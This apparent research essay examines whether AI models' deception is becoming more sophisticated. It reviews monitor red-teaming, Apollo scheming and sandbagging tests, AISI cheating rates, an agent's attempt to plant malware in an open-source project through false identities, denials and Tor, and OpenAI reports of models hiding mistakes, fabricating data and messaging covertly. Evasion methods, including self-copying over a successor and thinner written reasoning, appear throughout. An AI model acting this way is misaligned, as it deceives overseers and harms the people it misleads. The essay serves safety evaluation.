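Anthropic has more varied results for the monitor that reviews transcripts of Claude's work inside the company. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Anthropic tested two versions of the monitor, one of which wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

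| Planted material | Caught without written reasoning | Caught with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks generated by models | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Medium-effort human strategies | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| Best human strategy | About 0% | About 0% |

The last result is an example of an invisible top tier. If Anthropic had used only the attacks generated by models, the monitor would have seemed to catch 93% of attempts. The quality of planted cases depends on the people or models that make them, so a high catch rate applies only to attacks of similar quality.

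A tier of deception that detectors can't catch may also contain no cases. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, the models didn't name the ones the company already knew about. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview probably couldn't exploit those weaknesses competently without being told the details. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't find the best human strategy unaided, but a later model might.

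Another limit is the small size of the test. A second stage of the monitoring system discards 95% of flags before researchers see them. To test this stage, Anthropic added five planted transcripts to a day of ordinary traffic, and four came through. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 38% to 96%.

### The audit that missed a misaligned model

By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its alignment audits in four exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The audits succeeded in the first three. The fourth audit did not detect a model that Anthropic had trained to put flaws into code only in a pattern of use that the audit did not happen to reproduce.

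Anthropic regards this as consistent with its earlier statement that its audits may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the situations they cover. It adds that its staff did not use its models in the way that triggered the behaviour, so a real model with the same trait would not have caused harm unless staff changed how they used it. Its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour when it occurred, and its training monitors flagged the data that produced the model.

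This defence is reasonable for the risk at that time, but it depends on how people use the model. Anthropic itself considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, and a new tool could create them. The model also did not need to be very good at hiding for the failure to occur. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that would be difficult for audits to detect, but had not trained the model to avoid mentioning it elsewhere.

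The three earlier successes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Anthropic says it tried extensively to hide the misaligned trait in only one of its major exercises, and that exercise used a much less capable model, Claude Haiku 3.5. If audits succeed mostly on models that nobody tried hard to disguise, we can't tell from those successes how often audits would catch a well-disguised model.

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems exposed a similar gap. Anthropic says its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The audits missed this behaviour because their designers had not thought to test models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

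Developers can make planted cases harder to anticipate by asking outsiders to design some of them. They also need to hold some cases back while developing their detectors. If a developer adjusts a monitor until it catches every planted case, its score on those cases will overstate how well it catches anything else. Cases that the developers haven't seen or used to adjust the monitor give a fairer estimate.

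## What tests and disclosed incidents show

A direct test of the argument about caught cases would run the same detectors on several generations of models and have scorers grade the cases without knowing which model produced them. The tests and disclosures of 2025 and 2026 had other purposes and only partly meet these conditions.

### Apollo's comparison of older and newer models

In 2025, Apollo Research reran its December 2024 scheming tests on newer models, with one older model from each company (Claude Sonnet 3.6, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1) as a baseline. Apollo told the model to pursue its goal above everything else in one version of the tests, and stated the goal without this pressure in another. One test of sandbagging also had a version with no stated goal, in which a high score could lead to "unlearning", a procedure that removes abilities.

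More capable models schemed more often on average, but some of them schemed significantly more than the baseline on one task and significantly less on another.

Apollo based its judgement that newer models scheme more proactively and rigorously on reading transcripts. In one, the released version of Claude Opus 4 checked whether it had replaced its intended successor with a copy of itself. It compared the sizes of the two files in bytes, concluded that the swap had worked, and wrote a policy recommendation for the "new" model to find. Checking the result takes more planning than just copying the file, but it doesn't hide the swap.

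Apollo's staff found such cases by looking through thousands of runs for interesting behaviour, and Apollo says this kind of evidence is not a reliable metric. Apollo does not describe any blind scoring. A search for striking examples is also more likely to find them in models that scheme often. If one scheme in a hundred is extreme, a model that schemes 100 times has a 63% chance of producing at least one extreme case, and a model that schemes 300 times has a 95% chance. The newer models scheme more often, which could partly explain why their schemes seem more rigorous.

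The detectors stayed nearly the same, apart from repairs Apollo made when newer models noticed implausible file sizes and dates. In a quick check for evaluation awareness, Apollo found that models mentioned being tested, and acted on it, in less than 1% of cases. It couldn't check OpenAI's models this way because their written reasoning wasn't public.

Anthropic let Apollo publish results for both an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the released one. Without the strong instruction, the released model schemed about half as often as the early version across seven tests, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It showed no measurable scheming on four of the tests, though its overall rate was still higher than any Claude Sonnet model's. With the strong instruction, the two versions did not differ significantly overall, since the released model schemed less on four tests and more on three.

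These two versions would be a good test of the argument about caught cases, because the rate fell by half on the same tests. Scorers could check whether the released model's remaining schemes were more elaborate than the early version's, but Apollo compared only the rates. Its most extreme transcript, the one with the forged commitment, came from the early version, but Apollo chose it as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the typical scheme of either version.

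Apollo's tests also measure ability and inclination together. Apollo no longer trusts its earlier expectation that a strong enough instruction would override a model's own inclinations, so that the tests would measure only ability. The halved rate could mean that the released model was less willing to scheme, or that it recognized less often that scheming would help. Apollo considers only one test, sandbagging with no stated goal, to be a clean measure of inclination.

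### What remained after anti-scheming training

OpenAI and Apollo later tested a method for reducing scheming, described in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to cite and apply written rules against covert action. The training used a narrow set of situations, but the tests covered 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. OpenAI says different researchers had built these independently.

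| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of being tested before | Mentions of being tested after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The models' awareness of being tested changed after training, although the tests stayed the same. For a rough upper bound on the effect, suppose that every run in which a trained model mentioned being tested would otherwise have contained a covert action. If the figures in the table cover the same runs, the rates of covert action after training would then have been at most 4.9% for o3 and 5.8% for o4-mini, still well below the original rates. Stated awareness therefore can't explain the whole fall, though awareness that the models never wrote down could explain more of it.

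Models can also become more aware of being tested without any safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run designed only to improve capability. The share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

In some of the remaining failures, the model took a covert action without considering the rules. In others, it considered the rules and broke them anyway. In very rare cases, it invented a new principle or badly misrepresented an existing one. These categories describe how the model got around its rules, not how well it hid its actions. Failing to consult a rule takes no planning, and inventing a principle only gives the model a justification, which wouldn't mislead an overseer who never reads the reasoning. The failures were clearly rarer, but this description doesn't suggest that they were more elaborate.

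One of Apollo's examples from o3 shows what a more elaborate failure might look like. Researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging another test, and told it that discovery of the sandbagging would stop its deployment. In rare cases, o3 relied on the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately graded the transcript as honest. This lie depends on what the overseer can see, so it would score 2 for tailoring on the five-part scale. If lies like this made up a growing share of the failures after training, they would support the argument.

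Researchers would need many more runs to find out. Getting 100 covert actions takes about 770 runs at a rate of 13%, but 25,000 at 0.4%.

Another experiment shows that training can suppress a goal without removing it. The researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model followed the rules consistently in ordinary tests, but more determined testing still found cases where it broke them to pursue the hidden goal. The researchers hadn't tried to make the model resist the training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that tried to keep its goal would behave.

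The training's effect also faded slightly. After further training in skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the rules as slightly more optional.

Visible misbehaviour has continued to fall in later models. In July 2026, Apollo presented a paper on whether the models are becoming aligned or getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. The paper reports that the reinforcement learning used for real products increases this "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model would behave well wherever it expected a grade, so the number of caught cases could fall without any deception becoming more elaborate.

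### A scoring error that looked like scheming

A group of independent researchers adapted a community-built version of Apollo's test environment to see whether models behave differently when they think they aren't being tested. Each model read in a memo that it was either being evaluated or in real use, then worked on a task for up to 20 turns. The researchers subtracted the rate of covert actions under the evaluation memo from the rate under the real-use memo. A positive difference would mean that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested.

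The difference was close to zero for almost every scenario, goal and level of reasoning effort tested. The one large exception was a difference of 40 percentage points for o1 in a scenario where its goal was to survive.

When the researchers read the transcripts, they found an error in the scoring program. Some scenarios began with an empty results file, and the program recorded a covert violation if the model merely read that file on its first turn. A single violation marked the whole run as covert. Of 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false positives. After the correction, o1's difference fell to zero, and no statistically significant signal remained anywhere in the project.

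This contradicts the idea that models readily switch to scheming when they believe they are unobserved, but it doesn't show that they never act covertly. In a related test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 usually sabotaged, in secret, a harmful model that was about to be deployed. The researchers also couldn't rerun most of Apollo's original models, which were no longer available.

The same kind of error could create a false trend between model generations even if nobody changes the detector. The faulty program penalised models for the sensible habit of reading a file before writing to it. If newer models did this more often, their apparent rate of scheming would rise. Detection probabilities cancel in a comparison only if the detector is equally likely to catch the same deception in each model and doesn't flag a new model's honest habits as deception.

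The project also had the opposite problem. Its detector for covert actions found a response by Claude Opus 4.6 to the harmful model in only 12% of runs. A better classifier showed that Claude had responded in all 60, mostly by objecting openly in its report. One person labelled 35 transcripts by hand without seeing the classifier's results, and the labels matched in every case. This blind scoring covered whether a response was covert, open or absent, but not how sophisticated it was.

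### Cheating rates under a single monitor

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used one automated monitor to compare models in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates.

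| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating, and suggests that each developer's training methods matter more. The differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%, and the other two models' rates fall within that range.

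The same monitor checked every model's actions and written reasoning, but the available reasoning was less informative for some models. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 can vary how much it writes before each action, and The Decoder reports that it wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised. The monitor may therefore have missed more cheating in some models than in others, and AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds.

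Some of this cheating may not have been deceptive. AISI's categories record how the models cheated, for example by searching online or attacking a system outside the exercise, but not whether they hid it.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may come from honest misunderstandings of the rules, but scorers could still use them to rate persistence under questioning. They can't do that for most caught cases, because nobody questioned the agent.

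AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and it says that "to the best of our knowledge" no model cheated successfully without being caught. It also warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often.

### An attempted attack on an open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, which became known on 28 July 2026. In a comparison of seven models on two simulated networks, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

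| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The actions behind these figures weren't independent, so the figures may overstate the difference between models. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

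In the main episode, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to persuade them to accept the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper showing that a second false account then vouched for the code. The agent timed that account's comment to appear a few minutes after its own denial so that the comment would look independent.

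On the five-part scale, this episode would score 2 points each for planning, tailoring, handling of evidence and persistence, and 0 for consistency, because the agent's denial conflicted with code that anyone could read. The total of 8 out of 10 is higher than for the Gemini case, yet the concealment failed. A human maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment.

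AISI discovered the activity because the agent had also used Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, to get around some restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. A simpler attempt without Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

It is hard to say whether this was a near-miss. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. That margin describes how close the agent came to deceiving outsiders. AISI's staff could read the transcripts of every run once they had a reason to look, so the deception was probably much further from escaping their notice.

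AISI hasn't determined to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The false identities misled real people either way, so scorers can still record what the agent did. But an agent that thinks it is playing a role in an exercise may behave differently elsewhere. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task.

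AISI graded each event by its potential for harm and described the most serious ones in detail, which is enough for a rough score like the one above. Comparing model generations would also require cases from earlier models under similar conditions. AISI calls the behaviour new, but its earlier tests had no purpose-built monitoring either, so similar behaviour could have escaped notice. It is now auditing past evaluations for it and plans an independent review by METR. The audit could supply a baseline if the auditors search old and new transcripts in the same way.

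### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a regular process for disclosing misaligned behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* and Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* summarise the reports.

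| What the model did | Was it a deception attempt? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, added instructions to its task summaries on how to conceal mistakes | Yes, if it used them to mislead anyone |
| A model told future versions of itself to disregard normal constraints | Not by itself |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented earnings figures for a Californian county | Yes, because it presented the figures as genuine |
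| An agent uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited it as a source | Yes, if readers took the source to be independent |
| Models used an internal software repository as a message board | Unclear |
| Agents shared files through public file-hosting sites | Unclear |

The uploaded answer was a list of large lakes, which was correct according to Engadget. The agent lacked only the citation that the task required. A reviewer would have found no errors by checking the list against a map, and the link led to a page that agreed with it. The deception took just one extra step, but it was concealed well enough that it would probably get past many ordinary checks.

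The instructions in task summaries involve more planning. An agent on a long task may summarise its work so that it, or a later copy, can continue. An agent that includes instructions for hiding mistakes is preparing a false account before anyone asks for one. This would score 2 for planning, but it also leaves written evidence of the plan for anyone who reads the summaries.

The six cases OpenAI disclosed can't show whether deception is becoming more sophisticated. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI called them an initial set, not a comprehensive account, so the mix of cases depends on which ones OpenAI chose to include. To score sophistication from such reports, researchers would need to know how many runs OpenAI searched, how many similar cases it left out, which detector found each case and what the full transcripts contained.

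Delayed disclosure can also leave incidents out of a catalogue. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board. A catalogue compiled in August would have missed that incident.

OpenAI changed its detection methods over the same months. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model for long tasks that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs. Its cases from before and after these changes are therefore not directly comparable.

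### Measuring the ability to hide

Researchers can also test how well models hide things without relying on cases where a model was caught deceiving someone. The results are evidence for or against the premise that models are getting better at concealment.

The CoT-Control study (2026) tested how well 13 models could control what they write in their reasoning. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, which suggests that even the best of these models could seldom shape its reasoning on demand. This would make it hard for a model to deliberately hide a plan.

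However, reasoning can become less revealing even when a model isn't deliberately controlling it. Claude Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning before it acted, which left little for AISI's monitor to read. Nolan reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals. The decline doesn't show that Astra is hiding anything, but it lowers the detection probability for a monitor that relies on this text, whether or not the model intends it.

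At the same time, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Its system card for Astra lists universal monitoring of full runs, including written reasoning, among its new protections for internal use. Monitoring more runs tends to catch more deceptions, but less revealing reasoning makes each one harder to catch. Suppose an older monitor covered half of all runs and caught 60% of the deceptions in them, while a new one covers every run but catches only 30% because the reasoning reveals less. Both catch 30% of deceptions overall, but the new monitor would find a different mix if the deceptions it missed were mostly those that only the reasoning had revealed.

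The clearest claim that a newer model was more sophisticated than its predecessor concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship before Astra. According to the trade news site Forkast, AISI found that Sol took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks, and that it seemed to anticipate how someone might monitor it. Sol often omitted or played down cheating in its summaries for users, while calling it cheating in its own reasoning. In 76% of cases where it continued with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it.

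This pattern fits the argument about caught cases, since a newer model's deceptions were more elaborate and still visible. But Forkast's account includes no scale of sophistication, no number of cases for each model and no mention of blind scoring. It also shows that the finding depended heavily on monitors that read Sol's reasoning, because monitors that read only its actions were significantly less reliable. If a later model hid its sabotage equally well but wrote less about it in its reasoning, AISI would catch fewer cases, and the ones it caught might look cruder.

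### METR's reading of visible misconduct

In its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) treated reports of the model's misbehaviour as a reassuring sign, because OpenAI had detected and shared the behaviour, which was fairly overt. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring internal use extensively and with not training the model's written reasoning to look good. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

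This view is consistent, and evidence can count against it, if METR expects visible misconduct from a model that isn't hiding anything. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model conceals its worst behaviour, and that testers see plenty of misconduct 90% of the time if it doesn't conceal and 60% of the time if it does. Seeing misconduct then lowers the chance of concealment to 14%, and seeing none raises it to 50%. The second result depends on how often an honest model would show no misconduct. If better training made honest models as likely as concealing ones to show none, METR could learn nothing about concealment from not seeing any.

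METR also infers that OpenAI would have detected more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, because it detected these. That inference is weaker, because catching overt misconduct shows only that a detector works on overt misconduct. Anthropic's monitor caught 14 of 15 planted model-generated attacks, but almost none that used the best human strategy.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in Apollo's tests, Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, in which case its behaviour in them is better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Or it may have recognised them and not written this down. The first explanation would be somewhat surprising in a more capable model, given the rise from 2.0% to 20.6% in OpenAI's earlier training run. To tell the two apart, researchers could look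 for signs of test recognition in the model's internal activity, or compare its behaviour in obvious and realistic tests.
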